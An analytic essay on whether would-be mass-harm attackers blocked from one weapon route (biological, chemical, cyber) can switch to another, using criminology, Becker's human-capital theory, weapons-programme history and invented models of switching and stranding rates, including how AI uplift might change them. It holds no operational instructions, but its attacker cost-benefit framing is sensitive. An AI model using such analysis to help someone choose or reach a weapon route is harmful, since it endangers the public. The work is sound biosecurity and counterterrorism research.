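# Route-specific expertise as a limit on attackers' ability to switch weapons

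## What is the claim that attackers cannot easily change weapons?

A route is a kind of attack with its own skills, materials and contacts, and route-specific expertise is knowledge and skill that help with one route but are of little use for another. In the study of mass-harm weapons, this expertise is the basis for arguing that attackers cannot easily change weapons. The argument is that a person or group able to attempt a biological attack usually lacks what a chemical or cyber attack would take, and that the same is true for attackers who start with either of those. A defence that closes one route would therefore leave most of the attackers on it without an equally harmful alternative.

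A trained microbiologist who wants to kill many people may find that a biological attack is no longer feasible because suppliers refuse orders, colleagues have grown suspicious, and several attempts have failed. To do comparable harm with a cyberattack, this person would have to start almost from the beginning.

Learning to break into computer networks takes a long time, and years of laboratory work would probably shorten it very little. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) that training military personnel to break into adversaries' networks may take a year or more and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. DefenseScoop, a defence news site, gave the range as one to three years and $220,000 to $500,000 per person. Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, said in Hear This Idea's *Max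 Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that some countries believe a six-week course is enough, while others have come to think it takes at least a year. He added that many of the best hackers learned partly by playing around as children, and that militaries have struggled to turn that into a curriculum.

The microbiologist would also need to buy resources and find people. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) divides the needs of a serious cyber capability into people, exploits (ways of using a flaw in software), tools, infrastructure and organisation, and ranks people first. The Russian hacking group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. An attack that damages physical plant also requires engineers who know the plant. Stuxnet, the operation that the United States and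 Israel allegedly ran against Iran's nuclear centrifuges, involved rebuilding part of the Iranian installation to test the code, which took nuclear scientists as well as programmers. The microbiologist is unlikely to know either kind of specialist.

Smeets is describing military commands, and a lone attacker can do without the lawyers and press officers on his list. Less harmful attacks also require far less expertise. The criminals who hit Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, reached its billing system but not its pipeline controls, yet the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. The barrier therefore depends on how much harm the attacker wants to cause. It also depends on AI, since the training times above are for people who learned the skills themselves rather than relying on AI.

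### The argument, and what AI might do to it

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Each route needs its own expertise, materials and contacts.
2. These carry over poorly. Most of what an attacker has learned or built for one route is of little use on another.
3. Few attackers hold what two routes require.
4. So blocking one route strands most of the attackers who were using it: no other route of comparable harm is within their reach.

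Few people have both the motive to attack and the skill to use even one kind of weapon. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) makes this point about biology, where the people who want to commit an attack rarely have the expertise and resources to carry it out. An attacker who switches weapons needs the motive and two sets of skills, a combination that should be rarer still.

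Even if skills carry over poorly between routes, attackers with the skills for both may not be rare. One person may have trained in both, and a group can recruit people with the skills it lacks. The word "most" in the conclusion allows for such cases, but finding out how many there are takes evidence, not just reasoning about skills. The argument also doesn't require switching to be impossible. The claim is only that most attackers can't switch soon after their route closes. The microbiologist might become a capable intruder with a few free years, but that delay gives the police time to act and the attacker time to lose interest.

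A route is blocked when defences, controls or repeated failure have made it impractical for a given attacker, though it may stay open to others. Moving to another route afterwards is called substitution or switching, and criminologists call it displacement. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015), which studies what terrorist groups did after airports installed metal detectors, observes that counterterrorism debates tend to treat displacement as inevitable, whereas research on crime prevention finds that it is far from inevitable and often depends on the features of the particular offence. *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) calls such features "choice-structuring properties", roughly the payoffs and risks that an offender weighs in each kind of crime. Expertise belongs among them, because attackers gain nothing from an attack they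 cannot carry out.

General-purpose AI threatens this part of the argument. The microbiologist lacked a year or more of training in an unfamiliar field, but one AI system can answer questions about virology, chemistry and computer networks, whatever the user studied. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models in all three fields. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* (2025) reports that the institute concluded that some of the barriers confining risky research to trained specialists are eroding. The institute also found that the length of the cyber tasks AI systems can complete on their own was doubling every eight months, which matters for switching because attackers don't need to learn tasks they can hand over.

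Such help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than without it. The baseline is usually internet access alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, defines uplift in terms of people completing complex research tasks faster and with less expertise of their own. Measuring it requires a comparison group. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which 153 people with minimal experience in biology attempted tasks relevant to producing a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Four of the AI users and five of the others completed the core tasks, so the trial found no uplift.

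Uplift from AI can enable entry, where people who could not have used any route before become attackers, or switching, where an attacker who already had one route takes up a second. Public warnings tend to conflate the two. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people" (quoted by Transformer in *The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). According to a further passage, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), unskilled attackers stand to gain the most. Both warnings describe entry, which may well be the larger danger but does not by itself show that attackers can now switch. The review of AI and biosecurity comes closer to switching when it suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. Microbiology is adjacent to chemistry but not to network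 intrusion.

### Which skills travel

Economists studied skills that don't transfer between jobs long before anyone applied the idea to weapons. Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, asked who pays when a firm trains its workers, and found that it depends on where else the training is useful. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms. A machinist who learned the trade in the army is valuable to steel and aircraft companies, and a doctor who trained at one hospital can work at others. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Becker's examples include the training of fighter pilots and "missile men", whose skills had only minor civilian use. Completely specific training has no effect on the wage a worker could get elsewhere.

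If we replace firms with routes, the last sentence becomes the strongest possible version of premise 2, in which even an excellent microbiologist's skill is useless in a cyberattack. Few real cases are that extreme. Becker held that much on-the-job training is neither completely general nor completely specific, and treated it as the sum of a general part and a specific part. An attacker's training can be divided in the same way. Patience, secrecy, project planning and the habit of learning from failed trials would help on any route, but laboratory technique would not. Carry-over is the share of the training that is useful on the other route, and the argument holds only if that share is small in the skills without which the attack fails.

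A microbiologist's skills are general by Becker's measure, because many laboratories would hire for them. They are specific only when comparing routes of attack. Becker also noted that the value of training elsewhere depends on market conditions as well as on the training itself. The same skill can therefore tie its owner less to one route if the things the owner lacks become cheap to hire. An attacker who relies mostly on access to a capable AI system would lose little route-specific investment when a route closed and, as far as expertise goes, would be about as well placed on the next one.

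How far AI can do this depends on what sort of knowledge is missing. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on as text. Tacit knowledge is know-how that comes from practice and from contact with skilled people. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous in the 1960s, said that we can know more than we can tell. A standard example in biology is knowing why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time.

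In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins argues that tacit knowledge covers three things, relational, somatic and collective knowledge, which usually occur together and feel alike to the learner. Relational knowledge goes unspoken only because someone is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. Collins first studied scientists learning to build a new kind of laser, and much of what they lacked was relational. Somatic knowledge belongs to the body, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a social group. His example is a master baker's judgement of whether a loaf is good enough, a judgement that a machine still cannot make even when it does most of the baking.

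The distinction matters for AI. Collins holds that people can put relational knowledge into words, at least a bit at a time, but until someone does, a learner has to deal with a person who has it. A system that has absorbed many experts' writings and answers follow-up questions could replace some of that contact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) already credits general-purpose AI with providing some kinds of tacit knowledge, and with real-time troubleshooting by video and audio. Manual skill is harder for AI to supply than advice. How much of each kind of knowledge the different routes require is an empirical question that the label "tacit" does not answer.

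### Lone individuals, cells, groups and states

The argument applies more strongly to some kinds of attackers than to others. A lone individual acts without accomplices. A small cell is a handful of people who plan together without direction from a larger organisation. An organised group has members, money and a division of labour, as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo did when it ran a bioweapons programme. A state programme has a government's budget, laboratories and legal authority.

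The difference between individuals and organisations is mostly the number of people. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a hundred has the skills for some second route, and that groups draw their members at random. The chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one such person is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1 per cent for a lone individual, about 4 per cent for a cell of four and about 87 per cent for an organisation of two hundred. Real groups recruit among friends and fellow believers who share a background, so the true figures would rise more slowly with size. Still, a large organisation can look for someone with the missing skills, while a lone individual who starts recruiting has to tell somebody about the plan.

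The historical record, as far as it goes, fits this picture. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, compared plots with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and found that lone actors and autonomous cells had cruder, smaller and less frequent plots than formal terrorist organisations. In a talk reported in START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, Pinson said that such people "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". Ellis (2014) adds that military-grade weapons of these kinds are not normally accessible to them. Attackers who struggle with one route are unlikely to have a second available.

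The argument still applies in part to organised groups, because having a skilled member does not by itself give a group a capability. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) drew on the American and Soviet programmes to argue that the right information and expertise do not guarantee a weapon. Management, work organisation and social environment also decide the outcome, and they constrained Aum Shinrikyo and South Africa's programme too. Secrecy makes these problems harder by restricting how knowledge spreads. A group that opens a second route has to solve them again.

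The argument is weak for states because they have the money to hire microbiologists and hackers separately and run both programmes at once, even though skills carry over no better inside a government. Yet Smeets counts more than 40 states that have publicly set up military cyber commands and relatively few that have conducted operations to match. AI may also affect well-resourced organisations differently. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* (2026), says that it amplifies their existing expertise and does not remove the need for it.

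### Stranded from what?

The claim defended here is only that most attackers who are blocked from one route lose access to attacks of comparable harm. "Blocking a route strands the attacker" can also mean that the attacker can no longer commit any violence, and people often argue about one meaning using evidence about the other.

Attackers who are blocked from making a biological weapon may well turn to guns or explosives, which demand far less training, so the broader claim that they give up violence is hard to believe. The substitute attack would be simpler and usually less harmful than the one they wanted. Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors and cells largely fit their ambitions to their capabilities, so they would probably adapt to a closed route too. Criminologists would rightly count a move from a pathogen to a rifle as displacement, but it is not evidence against the narrower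 claim, because the attacker has still lost the more destructive option.

However, which attackers count as stranded depends on the baseline used to judge "comparable harm". Almost any blocked attacker has lost a great deal compared with the worst that a biological weapon could do in theory. But many have lost nothing compared with what they would realistically have achieved, because an untrained loner's crude plot might have hurt fewer people than a gun would. For them the fallback is the more dangerous weapon, so closing the biological route could make matters worse. The argument applies fully only to attackers who had a real prospect of causing mass harm by the route that closed. They are a small group, and they have also put the most effort into skills they can't use elsewhere.

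## What decides whether a blocked attacker switches, settles for less or gives up?

Criminologists often explain an offence as a choice that depends on what the offender expects to gain and lose. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, give a standard version: a crime becomes more likely when the chance of success times its benefits exceeds the chance of failure times its losses. The losses in such models are mostly arrest and punishment. A model of switching weapons also has to include the time and effort of learning to use the new one, which the attacker spends long before any arrest.

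### A switching condition

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An attacker blocked on route *q* is considering route *r*, which could do comparable harm. The net value of *r* to this attacker is

*V* = *p* × *B* − (*E* − *C* − *A*)

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds and *B* is what a successful attack is worth to the attacker. *E* is the full burden of gaining the expertise for *r* from nothing, counting money, time and the risk of discovery. *C*, the carry-over from *q*, is the part of *E* that the attacker's existing skills already cover, and *A* is the part that AI covers. *C* and *A* must not count the same skill twice, and the bracket can't fall below zero.

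The attacker switches to whichever route of comparable harm has the highest positive value. If no such route has positive value, the attacker is stranded and settles for a less harmful fallback, or gives up if even that doesn't seem worth attempting.

Suppose, for the microbiologist in the earlier example, that a successful cyberattack is worth 100 units and the chance of success after training is 30 per cent, so the expected gain is 30. Acquiring the expertise takes effort equivalent to 60 units, of which laboratory training already covers 5. Without AI, the net value is 30 − 55 = −25, so switching is not worthwhile. AI help worth 20 units raises the net value only to −5, which doesn't change the decision, but help worth 35 raises it to +10. Steady improvement in AI could therefore have no visible effect on a given attacker for years, then suddenly make switching worthwhile.

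An attacker with a fallback may not switch even when AI help makes switching worthwhile. Suppose an attack with guns is worth only 20 units but has an 80 per cent chance of success. After subtracting 4 units for preparation, its net value is 12. AI help worth 35 units would give the cyber route a net value of 10, making it worthwhile, but the microbiologist would still prefer guns. The cyber route becomes the better choice only when the help is worth more than 37. So fewer people will probably switch than are able to.

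Expertise is also useless without the necessary materials, equipment and access. The simplest way to represent these is as a yes-or-no gate. If the attacker cannot get what route *r* requires, *r* is excluded from the comparison, whatever its value. Suppose AI supplied all 55 units of the skill the microbiologist lacks. The cyber route would then be worth 30, its maximum in this example, but the microbiologist still could not switch to it without the required resources. Further progress in AI advice would make no difference until the microbiologist could get them. The gate should represent only things an attacker cannot get. In practice, many controls only delay attackers or raise their risk, and those belong in the formula as costs.

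Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the attacker's aim. Dugan and colleagues used the US Federal Aviation Administration's definition, under which hijackers succeed if they reach their destination and are not immediately killed or arrested. By that definition the hijackings of September 11, 2001 failed, although the hijackers arguably achieved what they wanted.

They also stress that offenders act on their perceived chance of success. An attacker who overrates an AI system's advice may abandon a workable fallback for an attack they can't carry out. That attacker has chosen a new route but can't use it to do comparable harm. Counting attempts would therefore overstate how many blocked attackers had found a route to comparable harm.

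### Counting switchers and newcomers

The stranding rate for a route is the share of attackers blocked on it who have no other route that offers comparable harm, a positive value and an open gate. Blocking a route strands most of its users if this rate is above one half.

Suppose there are only two routes, biological and cyber. Without AI, 10 people can use the biological route, 50 can use the cyber route, and one of them can use both. With AI, 12 people can use the biological route, 400 can use the cyber route, and 6 of them can use both. All 6 could already use the biological route before AI, so the two people who are new to that route can't switch to cyber if they are blocked.

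| Invented example | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can use the biological route | 10 | 12 |
| Can use both routes | 1 | 6 |
| Stranded if the biological route closes | 9 (90%) | 6 (50%) |
| Can use the cyber route | 50 | 400 |
| Can use at least one route | 59 | 406 |

AI has cut the stranding rate from 90 to 50 per cent, but this weakens the argument less than it seems to, because only five biologists who would have been stranded can now switch. Over the same period, AI has brought in 347 people who could not have used either route before, 2 through biology and 345 through cyber. Switching and entry together raise the number of people still able to attack after the biological route closes from 50 to 400, but switching accounts for only 5 of the additional 350.

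Blocking biology still leaves six people with no route they can use. Anyone who attributed the whole increase to switching would miss this and conclude that blocking biology had become pointless. In this example, the cyber route needs better defence, and would need it even if no biologist ever learned to use it.

The stranding rate also depends on which route closes. Closing the cyber route strands 49 of its 50 users (98 per cent) without AI and 394 of 400 (98.5 per cent) with it. The five biologists who gained a second route sharply lower the rate for biology, but the rate for cyber rises slightly because so many of the newcomers know only cyber. A single overall figure for how easily attackers switch would hide this difference.

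A high rate can also be misleading. If AI had brought 60 people within reach of a biological attack instead of 12, with the same 6 able to use the other route, the stranding rate would still be 90 per cent, even though six times as many biologists could switch as before AI and many more could attack. The rate measures how much a defence achieves against the people it stops, so judging the danger also requires knowing how many people could attack and how many could switch.

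### Who moves most easily

People who rely on AI for most of their skill have little to lose when a route closes. Suppose a novice has no biological or cyber training. A successful attack by either route has an expected gain of 30, but having to acquire the expertise subtracts 60. Without AI, both routes are therefore worth −30 and the novice attempts neither. If AI supplies 35 of those 60 units on each route, both are worth 5. The novice then loses nothing when the biological route closes, because the cyber route is equally good, but the trained microbiologist has to switch from a route worth 30 to one worth 10.

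The novice is still the weaker attacker of the two, so assuming that both have the same chance of success is generous to the novice. Novices of this kind count as new entrants because they could not use any route before, but they can also switch routes from the start. If AI created many of them, the stranding rate could fall even if no trained specialist became better able to switch.

AI is unlikely to help equally on every route, and uneven help draws novices to the better-supported route first. Suppose AI supplies 50 units on the cyber route and 35 on the biological one. The novice now values the cyber route at 20 and the biological route at 5, and chooses cyber even if neither route is blocked. The microbiologist would value the cyber route at 25, still less than the 30 from a biological attack, and so would not switch until blocked.

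AI also makes defences harder to evaluate. If biological plots became rarer after a new control on laboratory supplies, the control might have worked, or would-be attackers might have switched to whatever type of attack AI made easiest. Switching could even reduce harm, if attacks of that type usually kill fewer people.

A group that already includes both a microbiologist and a skilled network intruder can switch between biological and cyber attacks without retraining anyone. If defenders close the biological route, the group can still use the intruder's skills. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, describe terrorist groups as adjusting their "attack portfolios" in response to counterterrorism. This adjustment is easiest for groups that already have several weapons.

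Many groups have no other method ready when one is blocked. In *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, Jackson and Frelinger (2007) contrast the Provisional Irish Republican Army, which acquired and used a wide variety of weapons over a long period, with groups that used only one or two kinds of attack. They attribute such differences to a group's "technology strategy", meaning how readily the group takes up new technologies, how many it maintains and what it uses them for.

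A stranding rate that counts every attacker equally does not reflect this difference. If a defence blocks nine loners and one large organisation, and only the organisation has another route, the rate is 90 per cent. But the organisation may account for most of the expected harm, and a rate weighted by harm would then be far lower.

### Theories of weapon choice

The best-known economic theory of how terrorists choose between kinds of attack comes from Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, who adapted it from Gary Becker's economics of the household. Becker argued that families want flour and oven time only because they can combine them to produce meals. In Enders and Sandler's version, terrorists combine different kinds of attack to produce what they want, such as publicity or political instability, within a limited budget of money, people and time.

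Two kinds of attack are substitutes if either can produce what the group wants, and complements if each makes the other more useful. Enders and Sandler (1995), in *Terrorism*, use these ideas to model how terrorists would respond to government action. In their models, when one kind of attack becomes harder to carry out, a group does more of that attack's substitutes and less of its complements. Their earlier *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* found strong evidence of both relationships in attacks between 1968 and 1988.

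When two routes are complements, closing one can make attacks by the other less likely, the reverse of the usual worry about displacement. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, gives the anthrax letters of 2001 as an example of a complementary attack. He argues that different people were surely responsible for the letters and the September 11 hijackings, but that the letters exploited the fear the hijackings had created, and that the two together had more influence than either would have had alone.

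Switching also depends on the attacker's remaining budget. A barrier on one route makes the others more attractive by comparison, which encourages switching. Economists call this the substitution effect. But the attacker has also lost whatever they put into the blocked route, so they have less to spend on any other, which is the income effect. The switching condition accounts only for the substitution effect. An attacker who has spent years and savings on failed biological work may value the cyber route highly and still be unable to pay for it.

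Sandler concludes from the budget that policies that reduce terrorists' resources should cut attacks of every kind, whereas defences against one kind of attack encourage terrorists to switch to another. Cheap expertise from AI would have the opposite effect to reducing their resources. A group that saves on training for one route can spend the savings on another, including one where AI gives no help.

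The theory offers less support than it may seem to for the idea that attackers can switch from biology to cyber. In Enders and Sandler's model, terrorists treat two attacks as substitutes because of what the attacks achieve, and a pathogen and a cyberattack might both cause fear and disruption. But the two need almost entirely different skills, so an attacker who can carry out one may find it very hard to carry out the other, even if either would serve the purpose.

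Much of the substitution described in this literature requires little new expertise. Sandler's examples include terrorists who strike in a less protected country, bring forward attacks planned for later, or turn to tourists once business people hire bodyguards. In each case the attackers keep the weapon they know, so nearly all their expertise carries over. *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama summary of the research for general readers, states the limit explicitly: when one type of attack requires more resources, rational terrorists substitute into "other similar types of attacks".

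In 2007 Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, who approached the question from crime prevention, listed nine features that make a weapon attractive to terrorists, under the acronym MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Most of these fit into the switching condition. A destructive or enjoyable weapon is worth more to the attacker, a reliable one is more likely to succeed, an uncomplicated one requires less expertise, and access to an obtainable one isn't blocked.

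The list helps explain why attackers so often fall back on guns and explosives. A biological weapon might be far more destructive, but for most people it would be unreliable, complicated and hard to obtain. AI could make it less complicated without making it easier to obtain. The list does not weight its factors, so it cannot show how much extra destructiveness would make up for poor reliability, and researchers have yet to validate it against data.

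### Ideology, habit and prestige

All these theories assume that attackers compare options. One objection is that many attackers never do, or compare them on grounds that have little to do with what each would require or achieve.

Ideology affects what an attacker wants from a weapon. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler, left-wing terrorists generally wanted to limit casualties, while religious fundamentalist groups wanted to maximise them. A mass-harm weapon may have negative value to a group that wants few deaths, even if the weapon is free and certain to work. Blocking access to such a weapon does not disrupt that group's plans, because the group was never pursuing it.

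How habit affects the choice is less clear. Some researchers argue that terrorists are technologically conservative and prefer guns and bombs because they want their operations to work. Jackson and Frelinger classified a random sample of 5,000 attacks from 1980 to 2005 by weapon and found that explosives and firearms were the most common. Among the firebombings whose type they could identify, simple thrown devices outnumbered more sophisticated ones by almost nine to one.

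This pattern could reflect habit, but it fits equally well with a careful calculation that simple weapons are cheap and reliable, and it also fits an inability to make anything better. The three explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If attackers can't make better weapons, AI help should lead to more sophisticated attacks, but if they use simple ones out of habit, they may ignore the help for a long time.

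Prestige can tie an attacker to a particular weapon or pull them towards a new one. Gaibulloev and Sandler note in their discussion of hostage-taking that martyrdom or publicity can make a failed operation worthwhile, which weakens any deterrent that works by making failure likely. Someone who wants to be known for attempting a biological attack might persist after it has become hopeless. Success can also attract imitators. In a study of American hijackings between 1968 and 1972, reviewed by Dugan and colleagues, Holden found that each successful hijacking for extortion led to an average of two further attempts, whereas failed ones had no such effect.

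A rational-choice model can accommodate all of this if the analyst adjusts *B*, the value of success, and adds a value for failure. But if the analyst may choose *B* after seeing what the attacker did, the model can fit any behaviour and therefore predicts nothing. It is testable only when evidence about motives comes from something other than the behaviour being explained, such as a group's statements or its earlier choice of targets.

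Attackers may also overestimate how much a defence covers. Hsu and Apel point out that crime prevention is often followed by a "diffusion of benefits", in which offences also fall in places or among groups that the measure did not target. Someone who learns of several foiled biological plots may conclude that the authorities are watching chemists too. An attacker who could have switched then gives up because both routes seem less likely to succeed.

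With the most committed attackers, the more likely mistake is to assume that the difficulty of switching will stop them. Dugan and colleagues found that the security measures they studied reduced hijackings by people without terrorist aims but had no significant effect on terrorist hijackings. The switching condition gives one reason to expect this difference. If the microbiologist valued a successful cyberattack at 200 units instead of 100, the route would be worth 60 − 55 = 5 units even without help from AI, so years of retraining would seem worthwhile. For someone that determined, a requirement they can't meet or a lack of resources is a stronger barrier than the difficulty of learning.

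## How much of the skill for one kind of attack carries over to another?

An attacker's chance of switching routes depends heavily on how much of their skill carries over. The three routes draw on six broad kinds of skill: hands-on laboratory work, process engineering (turning a laboratory result into a reliable product in larger amounts), software and network knowledge, delivery, organisation, and secrecy. The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on what the work involves, because researchers have studied how know-how moves within biology much more closely than how it moves between routes.

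| Kind of skill | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Carry-over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory work | Essential, with living material | Essential, with non-living material | Not needed | Partial between biological and chemical |
| Process engineering | Needed for large attacks | Needed for large attacks | Useful only against industrial plant | Partial between biological and chemical, slight from chemical to cyber |
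| Software and networks | Helps with design and analysis | Helps a little | Essential | Slight |
| Delivery | Physical | Physical | Through networks | Partial between biological and chemical, none with cyber |
| Organisation | Needed for any team | Needed for any team | Needed for any team | High |
| Secrecy | Hiding people, premises and purchases | Hiding people, premises and purchases | Hiding digital traces | High for habits, partial for techniques |

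Attackers can reuse their skills in organisation and secrecy for another kind of attack, but most of their technical skills do not carry over, which makes switching harder. The number of shared skills is a misleading measure of how easily attackers can switch, because an attack can fail if they lack a single essential skill.

The amount of skill that carries over also varies widely. A chemist and a microbiologist both know how to work safely with dangerous material and how to repeat an experiment until it works, but only the microbiologist works with living material. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that this sets biological weapons apart from chemical and nuclear ones. Organisms react to their surroundings and to handling, and each kind requires its own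 expertise. In her account, experience with one bacterium helps only a little with another, so a programme that gives up on one organism and tries the next is nearly starting again. Some attackers may therefore find it hard to switch even from one biological weapon to another.

### Know-how that did not travel

Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the Soviet and American biological weapons programmes. Vector, a Soviet institute, opened in the 1970s with a staff of leading civilian virologists. Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that they needed about five years to acquire the expertise for weapons work, even though weapons scientists from another Russian institute were teaching them. The American programme had no experienced teachers, and its former scientists said it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough, despite help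 from universities such as Harvard and MIT. She adds that, according to earlier interviews with US nuclear weapons scientists, a civilian physicist takes five to ten years to become a weapons physicist.

The virologists at Vector stayed in their own discipline and had full government funding, so their task was much easier than that of an attacker who changes routes. If it took them five years, a programmer starting on biology should expect to need longer. But they had to satisfy a superpower's army, and an attacker with lower standards might stop sooner.

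Know-how also failed to transfer between sites doing the same work. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, describes how the Soviet Union sent an anthrax weapon designed in Russia to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The plant received detailed written instructions and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team of the original scientists came to work beside them. Adapting the method to local equipment, staff and conditions then took three more years of experiments. The plant took five years to produce the weapon, and the result differed from the Russian original.

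Her explanation is that individuals hold only some of this knowledge, often without realising it. Teams hold more, since no member knows everything the team can do, and this communal knowledge tends to disappear when the team separates. The rest is in an organisation's routines. So a cell that recruits one experienced chemist gets only what that chemist personally knows, which may be much less than the chemist's former laboratory could do.

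Kathleen Vogel, a social scientist who has worked with Ouagrham-Gormley, found something similar in open research. In 2002 a team in New York State built a poliovirus from commercially available materials and published the method, which alarmed Congress. Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* reports that one stage depended on judging by eye and feel when a preparation was ready. People without that sense failed to repeat the experiment, even with the written method and free access to the materials, and even specialists in the virus had trouble with it. Vogel also cites the sociologist Michael Lynch, who found that highly skilled scientists could not competently perform some published techniques until they had trained in the laboratory that introduced them.

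Experts are poor judges of how much knowledge this work takes, because they stop noticing what they know. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each one he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, until he concluded that it wasn't so simple. American veterans did the same. An interviewer who expects difficulties can lead people to find them, but the failures at Stepnogorsk are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

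Skills also fade. In the early 2000s, after many experienced staff had retired, the US government struggled to reproduce a foam material for the warheads of its Trident missiles. *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), an earlier paper by Vogel on scientists from a Kazakh weapons facility, argues that governments need ways to measure how fast such knowledge erodes. A group that leaves a route and later wants to return may find that it has lost some of its skill.

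### Are these barriers specific to a route?

The political scientist Jacques Hymans raised a serious objection to Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book on these programmes, *Barriers to Bioweapons*. His review appears with three others and her reply in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). Hymans accepts that biological weapons are very hard to make, but he reads the book as showing that the main barriers are those of all "big science": building teams of skilled people who co-operate, giving them freedom, resources and clear goals, and doing all this in secret.

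If he is right, much of the difficulty has little to do with biology. A group that failed because its leaders punished honest reporting would probably fail at chemistry too, because of bad management rather than narrow skills. A group that had learned to run a research team could use that skill on its next route. The history of these programmes is therefore better evidence that most attackers fail than that capable attackers can't switch. Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that weapons projects share many features with other technical projects, but maintains that living organisms add problems that other weapons don't have.

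Hymans also complains that the book never clearly defines success. It treats South Africa's programme as a failure, but he points out that the programme's main task was to make assassination weapons, and that death squads used them extensively. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that she counts only weapons able to cause mass casualties. Her test is the right one for asking whether stranded attackers lose access to mass harm, though South Africa shows that a programme can fall far short of it and still kill people.

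Hymans's other example is harder to dismiss. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans says it might have killed tens of thousands had the wind blown towards the city. According to the book, the Soviet Union was then still years from large-scale testing of its anthrax weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the leak was an accident involving an unfinished product. That description is correct, but it doesn't resolve Hymans's worry. Armies want weapons that are precise, predictable and safe for their own troops, and a programme that can't produce them may still be able to do enormous harm. The times from Vector and the American programme could therefore overstate how long a less demanding attacker would need.

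### The case for de-skilling

Other scholars think this history is a poor guide to the future because technology keeps reducing the skill that biology requires. In *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, Tucker (2011) reviewed the dispute. Supporters of the de-skilling view, such as Chris Chyba of Princeton, expect people with basic scientific training to be able to build whole genomes as companies automate and sell this work. They can point to several genetic-engineering techniques, once limited to specialists, that undergraduates and even advanced high-school students can now use. Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and Scott Mohr go further and describe synthetic biology, which aims to build organisms from standard parts, as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

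Tucker found that de-skilling had at the time reached only a few steps of a long process, and that standard parts often behaved unpredictably when researchers combined them. Ready-made kits did not necessarily remove the need for judgement in a particular experiment. He also cited the historian Helen Anne Curry's work on plant breeding between 1925 and 1955, when promoters promised that radium, X-rays and chemicals would soon let amateur gardeners create new varieties. The methods did produce new roses and orchids, but amateurs never took them over.

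Uneven de-skilling matters because an attacker has to get every step right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five steps and that a novice has a 50 per cent chance at each, independently of the others. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If a kit makes one step certain, the chance rises only to about 6 per cent. If four steps are certain, it is 50 per cent. Early de-skilling may therefore look dramatic in the laboratory but add little danger compared with the last few improvements.

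Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, collected examples from student teams and amateur clubs of people trying biology without the training. In one student team, a member who had planned to do both computer modelling and laboratory work gave up the laboratory after a few weeks, because the project was too short to learn the basics. Examples of someone trying to move from computing to laboratory work are rare, but this is one student on one project, and running out of time doesn't show that the student lacked the ability. Members of an amateur club in Manchester found that measuring out small volumes of liquid was harder than it looked, and the more experienced among them said it had taken weeks to learn.

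However, the same example that shows tacit knowledge is real also shows that some of it takes only weeks to acquire, not years. Jefferson and colleagues make a better point by comparing the problem to building aircraft. Engineers build planes systematically from well-understood parts, but this hasn't enabled members of the public to build and fly an airliner. Standardisation removes the need for some craft skills but creates a need for new ones, such as finding the fault when a complicated assembly doesn't work.

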